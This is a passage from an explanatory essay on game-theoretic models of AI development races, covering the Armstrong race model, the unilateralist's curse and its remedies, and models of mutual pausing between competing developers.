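With private knowledge, the weakest possible team has almost no chance of winning carefully, so it gives up safety. A slightly stronger team has to cut its own safety to stay ahead of teams like that, and so does each stronger team in turn. Lower enmity does little to relieve this pressure. A team's safety is its capability divided by *T*, which is never less than 1, so safety can't exceed capability, which is at most 0.4 in this example. With public knowledge, the leader has to deter only one known rival. At an enmity of 0.5, that rival would often prefer a safe defeat to a dangerous victory, so the leader can set its safety at twice its lead.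 Its average lead is 0.133, which gives an average safety of 27%. With private knowledge, the winner's average capability is 0.267 and *T* is 1.5, which gives an average safety of 18%.

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge over a wide range of values. Under the formulas, this holds for any number of teams whenever *μ* is less than *e* and *e* is less than 1. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it holds until *μ* reaches about 1.7, where the risk is still about 27%. At larger values, private knowledge is safer, and the gap widens as *μ* grows. Under private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ. Under public knowledge, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*.

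Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) complicates this advice by citing a model of two firms in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

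### How much depends on enmity

The highest risks in the table occur only when teams hate losing. With five teams and *μ* still at 2, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 67% to 22% when capabilities are public and to 10% when they are private. Uninformed teams become fully safe at this lower *e*.

An enmity as low as 0.2 can describe selfish teams that take disaster seriously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than winning is good, and presents this as an advance on the 2013 model. It values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1. However, only the relative distances between the payoffs affect a team's choices. Rescaling them so that a catastrophe is 0 and a win is 1 makes a safe loss 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), which is the 2013 model with an enmity of *W*/(1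 + *C*). A state that gets nothing from a safe loss (*W* = 1) and thinks a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 4) has an enmity of 0.2.

Selfish competitors in the model need not run terrible risks, but they do if they see a rival's success as nearly as bad as catastrophe, either because they fear the rival or because they underrate the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

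Enmity is also the easiest quantity to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. If every firm pledges a share *τ*, and regards the donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity becomes *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half their profits to causes they like fairly well (*d* = 0.2), their effective enmity falls to 0.56. For five firms with public capabilities and a *μ* of 2, this reduces the risk from 67% to 49%. The clause only works if all the competitors sign and the winner, who may by then be very powerful, keeps the promise.

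The model gives every team the same enmity, but the public-information argument does not require this. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, so the leader's own enmity has no effect. A benevolent leader with a hostile rival close behind therefore has to cut its safety as much as a hostile leader would. With only two teams, a runner-up that does not mind losing puts no pressure on the leader, which can then be fully careful.

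### Luck, losers and repeated choices

In the 2013 model, a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and replace it with a contest involving luck. For two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

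More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. For two states that don't know their capabilities, equilibrium safety is the 2013 value, *μ*/(2*e*), divided by a number that falls below 1 as luck matters more, which raises safety. Research with uncertain results should therefore be less dangerous than the 2013 formulas imply.

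Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which has the opposite effect. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety becomes a public good because each state bears the full delay from its own precautions, while its protection depends partly on what the other state does. If several developers finish powerful systems within months of each other, this version seems more realistic than one in which the race ends with the first system.

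The effect of a long lead is also less certain than the public-information formula suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control its risks. In its model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. The 2013 model does not include a desperate laggard, because a team that is far behind cannot affect the outcome.

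The model also has each team choose its level of safety just once, and calculates only where the gradual trimming of precautions ends. A real developer can start carefully and speed up, or slow down when its system starts to look dangerous, and its rivals can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every date, from a complete pause to an all-out race. At intermediate levels of hazard, the firms may either both race or both slow down in equilibrium. So an outcome that looks inevitable when teams choose once may be one of several when they can react to each other.

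Teams can also earn income before the race ends. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds and share the market for intermediate products in proportion to their speed. A team that works unsafely may be found out and earn nothing from that round's products. This risk gives teams a reason to be careful that they lack when the only prize comes at the end.

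### Does safety always cost speed?

In the model, each unit of safety a team adds lowers its score by one unit. Bostrom retold the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage questioned whether safety and capability trade off in this way. Customers may prefer ethical companies, and many researchers care about safety for its own sake. If AI develops as something that works closely with people over long periods, making it safe may be part of making it useful. Brundage thought the model as it stood was too simple to fit reality, and valued it mainly for testing assumptions and prompting better models.

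One reader replied that such helpful incentives need no attention, and that effort should go where incentives discourage safety. That is reasonable advice about priorities, but it doesn't settle how large the conflict is. Teams will take any precaution that is in their own interest, so *s* is best read as measuring only the precautions beyond these. In the model, a team with an *s* of 0 is certain to cause a disaster. If the precautions teams would take anyway already prevent most disasters, the true risk at that point is much lower, and so are all the percentages in the table. The direction of the results would stay the same, because extra teams would still erode the further precautions.

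A model built differently gives some support to the finding that more teams reduce safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the risk of doom once someone succeeds is higher. In the 2013 model, a new team takes no staff or money from the others, and merging two teams just removes one of them. The agreement between the two models suggests that the finding does not depend on how teams get their resources.

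### What the model implies for a cautious team

In the 2013 paper's model, every team has the same enmity, draws its capability from the same range and follows the same rule, so a team's safety level depends on its position in the race, not its character. The model therefore has no distinctively cautious team, which is the kind the race-to-safety argument is about, and any lesson for that argument is an inference.

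The inference is strongest for a newcomer that means well but competes like everyone else after joining. Such a team can have good reason to enter and still make the race more dangerous. Suppose *μ* is 2, *e* is 0.5, each team knows only its own capability, and an outsider values a safe success by someone else at 1 − *e*, as a losing team does. With two teams the risk is 19%, so the outsider's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41. If it joins, the risk rises to 25%, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.75 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5), or 0.50. The newcomer gains by joining and might sincerely describe its entry as an improvement, even though each original team's expected payoff falls from 0.61 to 0.50.

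The model supplies only part of the break-even calculation for a team that really would stay more careful. With private knowledge, a *μ* of 2 and an *e* of 1, a third competitor raises the risk of catastrophe from 33% to 50%. If a cautious third team provoked the same reaction but had only a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it won, it would need a 42% chance of winning to keep the total risk at 33%. An ordinary third team wins a third of the time, and a more careful one would win less often, so its entry would raise the total risk. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because rivals may not cut safety as much against a team they expect to be slow.

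In some cases, adding a team lowers the risk. At a *μ* of 5 and an *e* of 0.5, with private knowledge, a third team reduces it from 3.0% to 1.6% without being any more cautious than the others. Someone who believes that skill counts for much more than haste, and that developers know little about each other, could therefore cite the model in favour of entry. But the model doesn't include a team committed to safety, so it can't show how rivals would respond to one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do model a cautious public developer, and find that its entry can improve welfare in some environments.

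## The unilateralist's curse: why well-meaning actors go ahead too often

Developers who care only about the common good have no motive to cut safety, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model. But as a group they can still go ahead with something that most of them think is a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and gave it a simple mathematical form. A revised version appeared as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

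In one invented example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. In another, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

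In one real case, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. In another case, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than spreading the knowledge would. Probably only four governments knew the secret at the time, and each had decided to keep it.

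### How the risk grows with the number of actors

The model has *n* agents, any one of whom can carry out an initiative alone. The initiative's true value, *V*, is its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever acts. Each agent has only an estimate of *V*, equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so no individual agent is biased.

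Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts wrongly only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of 15.9%. All *n* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead is 57.8% for five agents and 82.2% for ten. The next table gives this chance for other values of *V*.

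| True value | One agent | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 97.5% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 82.2% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The curse matters most for initiatives whose net harm is about the size of a typical error or smaller. Almost everyone can see that an initiative worth −3 is a mistake. But if the errors were three times as large, it would go ahead as often as one worth −1 does here, so the curse gets worse as the evidence gets poorer.

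Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the group's collective judgement improves as the group grows. But when any one agent can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate gets worse as the group grows. On average, it is too high by 1.16 standard deviations with five agents and by 1.54 with ten.

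Economists already knew this effect from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them. The company that most overestimates the oil tends to win, and so to pay too much. The same statistics apply to the unilateralist's curse, even though its agents want to do good rather than make a profit.

### How a rational agent corrects for the curse

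A sensible bidder in an auction bids less than its estimate of the item's value, because it knows that if it wins, its estimate was probably the highest. An altruist can make a similar correction without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if everybody else holds back, so it should ask what the initiative is likely to be worth in that case.

Suppose there are two agents, and the true values of initiatives like this one average zero and vary as much as the agents' errors in estimating them. An agent whose estimate is 0.2 should then expect the true value to be half that, 0.1, because high estimates tend to be partly error. If it were the only agent, it should go ahead. But if the other agent has held back because its own estimate was negative, the expected value falls to about −0.25, and the first agent should hold back too.

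The other agent may be reasoning in the same way. If so, it might have held back despite a slightly positive estimate, and its restraint is weaker evidence against the initiative. Allowing for this, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold is about 1. If all four use that threshold instead of acting on any positive estimate, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 49.9% to 8.8%, but the chance that they miss an initiative worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6%.

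Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if identical agents with the same aims cannot communicate, the best policy they can all follow is also a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the teams in the arms race, these agents have no reason to defect from that policy, and they need only understand their situation to follow it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, goes further and argues that the curse applies only to irrational agents. In its simpler model, a paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of it. Suppose every scientist with a favourable impression publishes. A scientist who assumes that nobody else will publish must then conclude that all the others had unfavourable impressions, and so should not publish. This naive policy is therefore not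 an equilibrium. But if all the scientists stay silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information, and one with a favourable impression should publish. In the symmetric equilibrium, each scientist publishes on a favourable impression only some of the time.

This prevents the worst result but leaves a lot of error. In the post's example, fifteen scientists have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and they think publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If they are naive, a harmful paper appears 98.7% of the time. In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears 43% of the time and a good one fails to appear 18% of the time, for an average error of about 30%. Any one of them deciding for the whole group would be wrong only 25% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong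 1.7% of the time, so the scientists would do much better by sharing their impressions than by acting rationally without communicating.

People also correct less than they should. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a seller's acceptance of a bid revealed something about the item's value. When ignoring this would make buyers bid too much, they bid 3.78 on average, compared with about 3.00 for fully rational buyers. When ignoring it would make them bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When it made no difference, they bid 2.03, close to the rational 2.00. So the buyers could calculate a good bid, but they neglected what its acceptance implied. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and others, which found that companies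 bid very rationally in federal auctions. But those companies bid often and learn from their losses, which nobody can do with a catastrophe.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, an agent who acts for the common good and knows that others could also act alone should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to make this adjustment.

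The agents can share their evidence and arguments before anyone decides. Where possible, this works best, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and they may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes sharing the information is the dangerous step, as in the airborne HIV example.

If the agents can't talk to each other, each can adjust its own estimate as described above. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this is usually feasible, because people have a limited ability to calculate and the value of a real initiative is seldom a simple number.

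The last way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, helps because the group then makes mistakes no more often than one person does. It is better to obey existing laws and customs that restrain people from acting alone, or to hold a majority vote and accept the result. An agent that cannot arrange a vote can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

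These rules give very different results when there are five agents. The errors below follow from the same assumptions as before.

| Rule | Goes ahead when the value is −1 | Holds back when the value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each uses the best raised threshold | about 8% | about 5% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
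| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Scientists have used such rules. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A group of journals later agreed to screen papers for easily misused information, after two studies that some people thought could help people make biological weapons.

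National laws do not solve the problem when the initiative affects the whole world, since the country that judges it most favourably will probably allow it. It also matters who gets a vote. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues describe three agents who could act, two of whom are in favour, while millions of people who would suffer the effects are against. Conversely, they add that if four nations agree to accept the result of a vote and a fifth plans to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote.

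### When one member can block a good action

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. The agent with the lowest estimate of its value then decides, and good plans fail too often. With five agents and a plan worth +1, at least one will wrongly refuse 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him. Only the giantess Þökk refused, so he stayed dead. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good.

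The two forms of the curse can reinforce each other. A single developer can build a dangerous AI, but an agreement not to build it may need every leading developer to join. Even if they all wanted the best for humanity, any one of them could build the AI because it was too optimistic about its system, or block the agreement because it was too pessimistic about whether it would work. This combination, which Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss, suggests that well-meaning developers would build too often and make too few agreements, unless they could settle for an agreement among most of them.

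A safety rule can also create the reverse of the curse. If every laboratory in a group has to approve the release of a system, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group will hold back some systems that it should release. Whether this is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A group that considers a wrong release a hundred times worse than a wrong delay might accept many unnecessary delays. A majority vote treats the two errors alike, which fits the symmetric values in the model better than a risk of catastrophe.

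### Objections from history and from existing institutions

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online post, argues that many of the people who most improved the world acted against the opinion of those around them, and gives Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov as examples. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. In the post's view, opponents of an action that really is dangerous should point to the specific harm.

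Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not at all clear that the principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had always followed it. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed with the decision. In the 2013 version, they also concede that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing.

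They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They add that if past societies demanded far too much obedience, the curse may have helped by counteracting that.

To put that last reply in numbers, suppose an initiative is worth +1, but a shared prejudice lowers all five agents' estimates by 1.5. Each agent has a 31% chance of judging it good. The initiative goes ahead 84% of the time if any agent can act alone, but only 17% of the time if they vote. Majority voting corrects for independent errors, but not for an error that most voters share. Deferring to the majority can therefore be harmful in a field with strong common prejudices.

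The 2013 version argues that if lone action has usually turned out well because people were lucky, there is still every reason to adopt the principle. The benefits of lone action may have come from a single large bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed. But if lone action did good because it offset an excess of conformity, and that excess still exists, removing the curse could make things worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it, so conforming deliberately as well would be too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the excess varies from one field to another, and that science now rewards originality.

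The list of heroes supports the objection less well than it appears to. One commenter on the post points out that the curse concerns people who share aims but disagree about how to achieve them. Schindler and Tubman faced opponents with very different aims. Petrov, a Soviet officer, used his own judgement to hold back in 1983, when he treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The staff of *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb for what they took to be the public good, which counts against the post's claim that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in areas such as weapons technology.

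In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur can pursue an idea that most people consider worthless, because the business will fail if they are right. He finds it hard to imagine one city starting to cool the planet over the rest of the world's objections, since countries generally negotiate about such things.

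Armstrong thinks the curse matters where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. He wrote that future AI meets all three conditions. This also seems the best answer to the argument from history. A society can tolerate many bold failures if it can notice them and recover, as it could with most of the mavericks' ideas, but it cannot learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that harms everyone.

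### Errors that the whole group shares

The high figures for five and ten agents depend on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often use similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance in each agent's error comes from a common source, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 41%. If the errors were identical, it would be 15.9%, the same as for a single agent.

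Shared errors also weaken the remedy. If half the variance in the actors' errors is shared, a majority vote of five is wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the errors are independent. The vote still helps, but much less than in the simple model.

One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. An action the guru favours appears to have wide support but rests on one person's judgement. The commenter therefore recommends that people form their opinions independently and combine them before any important action, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. If laboratories pressure their staff to agree, they lose the independent opinions that make a vote useful.

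### Trusting one's own caution

Joseph Rotblat's story shows how the curse can affect someone who fears a dangerous rival. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Bostrom et al. recount that when the war began he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, two errors that had both favoured going ahead.

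Some recent work connects the curse with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may be subject to it, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome. The most detailed treatment is by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who describes a "saviour's trap" for developers who believe they are safer than their rivals. Such a developer has an extra motive to deploy first, equal to

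*D* × (its own chance of being safe − its rival's chance of being safe),

where *D* is the cost of a catastrophe. If *D* is 100 and the developer puts the two chances at 90% and 70%, this "saviour premium" is 20. When deployment costs 10, the developer would rather deploy an AI that earns it nothing than let the rival go first. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

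Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. Tan's model contains no random errors of judgement, and the premium is just as large if the developer is right about being safer. The model explains why a developer that believes it is cautious hurries, but not why that belief is likely to be wrong.

The original curse can provide that explanation, although neither Tan nor Bostrom and colleagues work it out for AI developers. A cautious team enters the race if it thinks its own catastrophe risk, *q*, is low enough. Teams that underestimate *q* are therefore more likely to enter than teams that overestimate it. As a result, the teams that enter will be too optimistic on average, even if the whole group that considered entering was not.

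Van den Steen (2004) described the general effect in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showing that people who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. They also believe too often that they will do better than others. In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers did not allow for this overestimation and expected too much of the options they chose.

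To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that the risk is 30% if a new team stays out and 35% if it enters and a rival wins. A team with a 25% chance of winning then lowers the total risk only if its *q* is below 15%. Suppose also that every possible team has a true *q* of 25%, so none should enter, and that their estimates of it vary around 25% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each team then has a 15.9% chance of entering by mistake. If ten teams decide independently, the chance that at least one enters is 82.2%, as in the original model.

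A team that enters this way estimates its own risk at just under 10% on average, when it is really 25%. It believes that entering lowers the total risk from 30% to about 29%, but entering actually raises the total to 32.5%, even though no team is reckless or dishonest.

Assuming that all teams are equally dangerous overstates the risk from careful ones. Suppose instead that their true risks also vary around 25%, with the same spread as the errors. The average entrant then estimates its risk at about 7%, while its true risk is about 16%. Half of the gap between its estimate and 25% reflects a lower true risk, and the other half is error. Entry by such teams does little harm on average, since 16% is only just above the limit of 15%. A team that understood this would move its estimate halfway towards the typical risk of 25%, so it would enter only if its first estimate was below 5%.

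How strongly the effect applies to AI therefore depends on whether developers differ more in how safe they actually are or in their errors when judging their own safety. Nobody has measured either. The errors are probably large while researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an advanced system is safe. Good outside evaluations of each team's methods would reduce these errors.

The people who found AI companies generally take the danger seriously. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that executives at many leading laboratories have acknowledged a substantial chance that the technology will kill everyone. It quotes Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is consistent with the selection effect, because a team decides by comparing itself with its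 rivals. Someone who puts the risk at 60% if they stay out and 40% if they win may be eager to enter. Such a person can be wrong by underestimating their own risk or, like Rotblat, by overestimating their rivals' risk.

### How an AI race differs from a one-off release

The model of the curse assumes that the outcome is the same whoever acts. For example, once a scientist publishes a dangerous discovery, it is public no matter who published it. The race-to-safety argument instead rests on the claim that the outcome depends on who builds the AI. A cautious team can reasonably answer that its AI and a careless rival's are different initiatives with different values, but it then has to defend its estimate of that difference, which is subject to the same kind of error.

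The reasoning that leads a rational agent to hold back also changes. In the original model, an agent imagines that everyone else has declined to act and treats their restraint as evidence against acting. That fits the first group to consider a serious attempt at powerful AI, but not a team deciding whether to join five others that are already building, because its restraint would not stop them. The others' decision to build might even be evidence in favour of building if they were acting for the common good, but it is weak evidence if they want profits or power.

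Much therefore depends on the belief that someone else will build the AI anyway. Founders have to estimate how likely that is too, and those most convinced of it are the most likely to start. If several groups each start because they are sure another will, they can create the race they expected, and someone looking at it afterwards would conclude that they had been right.

More competitors do not always mean more reckless behaviour. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity can be an equilibrium, which resembles the curse. But the main source of danger is having a second competitor at all, and further players make the competition less reckless. The formula for the curse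 therefore can't be applied to a race just by counting the companies in it.

The unilateralist's curse applies better to particular decisions within a race, when one developer can expose everyone to a danger that the others have so far avoided. Examples include publishing a method that makes dangerous systems easy to build and switching on a system far more capable than any before it. A company that stays in the race will face many such decisions. If it makes ten, each with an independent 15.9% chance of a wrong release, the chance of at least one wrong release is again 82.2%, even without any rivals. The same staff would probably repeat some of their errors, which would lower the figure.

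A developer following the principle of conformity would have to choose carefully whom to ask. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act can leave out people who could have acquired the ability but decided against it because they thought the initiative was bad. A vote among AI companies would leave out every researcher who refused to build powerful systems because of the danger. Those researchers may not know what a company knows about its system, and telling them could spread dangerous knowledge. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the insiders imagine how the outsiders would vote if they had the same information.

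## The case for stopping together, and whether shared danger is enough to deter a race

The race-to-safety argument assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one team decides. But if all competitors would suffer the same catastrophe, each has a selfish reason to want everyone to stop. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be hard to reach when both sides want it.

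### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, replies to a commentator who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In its game, two players each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. Otherwise, the first superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, in which case each player loses *D*. If it doesn't cause a catastrophe, its builder gains *W* and the other player loses *L*.

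Suppose the rival pauses. A player that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and this is less than 0 when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Now suppose the rival builds. Only the first AI matters in this game, so the risk is *q* whether or not the player builds too. Building gives the player an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, so it is the best response unless catastrophe is certain.

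The table gives one player's expected payoff when *W* and *L* are both 1 and *D* is 9.

| Catastrophe risk | Player's choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better in both columns, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each player does best to copy the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both pause and one where both build, and both players prefer the first. Neither player would break an agreement to pause as long as it believed the other was keeping it.

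The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk at 10% or more, so by its figures they should want such an agreement. That conclusion depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which reflects values as much as evidence. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save their own life may think winning is nearly as good as a catastrophe is bad. Their threshold for wanting an agreement would then be close to 50%.

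### How sure each side has to be

Above the threshold, the difficulty is that each side needs enough confidence that the other will pause. If *W* and *L* are equal, pausing is the better choice when the chance that the rival pauses is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). With *D* still nine times *W*, the required chance is 90% when the risk is 11%, 63% when it is 15%, and 26% when it is 30%. An agreement just above the threshold is therefore possible in principle, but each side must be nearly certain that the other will pause. An agreement becomes much easier to sustain as the danger grows.

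The essay points out that *L*, which measures how bad it is to lose, does not affect the threshold, because a player deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares a risky victory with the status quo, and neither involves losing. But *L* does affect how sure a player must be that the other will keep the pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required chance at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%. Players who fear a hostile winner would therefore still benefit from an agreement, but would find it harder to trust.

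The need for assurance also depends on the assumption that the second AI is harmless. If every AI has its own independent chance, *q*, of causing a catastrophe, building in response to a rival adds danger. With *W* and *L* at 1 and *D* at 9, if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, a player does better to pause even when its rival builds, so neither side needs to trust the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that dangerous losers make a race worse, but the states in their model choose only how careful to be, not whether to build.

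Below the threshold, the players might still restrain each other if they meet repeatedly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that the promise of future cooperation and the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. This works only if the race lasts long enough for someone to notice a breach and respond.

### Two firms that can change speed at any time

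Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety level, meaning how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always gains capability faster than the safety level rises.

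A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the safety level. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. The firms care only about profit. They always know both capabilities, the safety level, and whether a disaster has occurred.

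Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

The conditions for each pattern have a simple explanation. Firms that pace give up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time compared with racing. If both slow down, each loses the growth from its own capability but escapes the damage from its rival's, so the net cost is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In return they avoid the hazard. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium when

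effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

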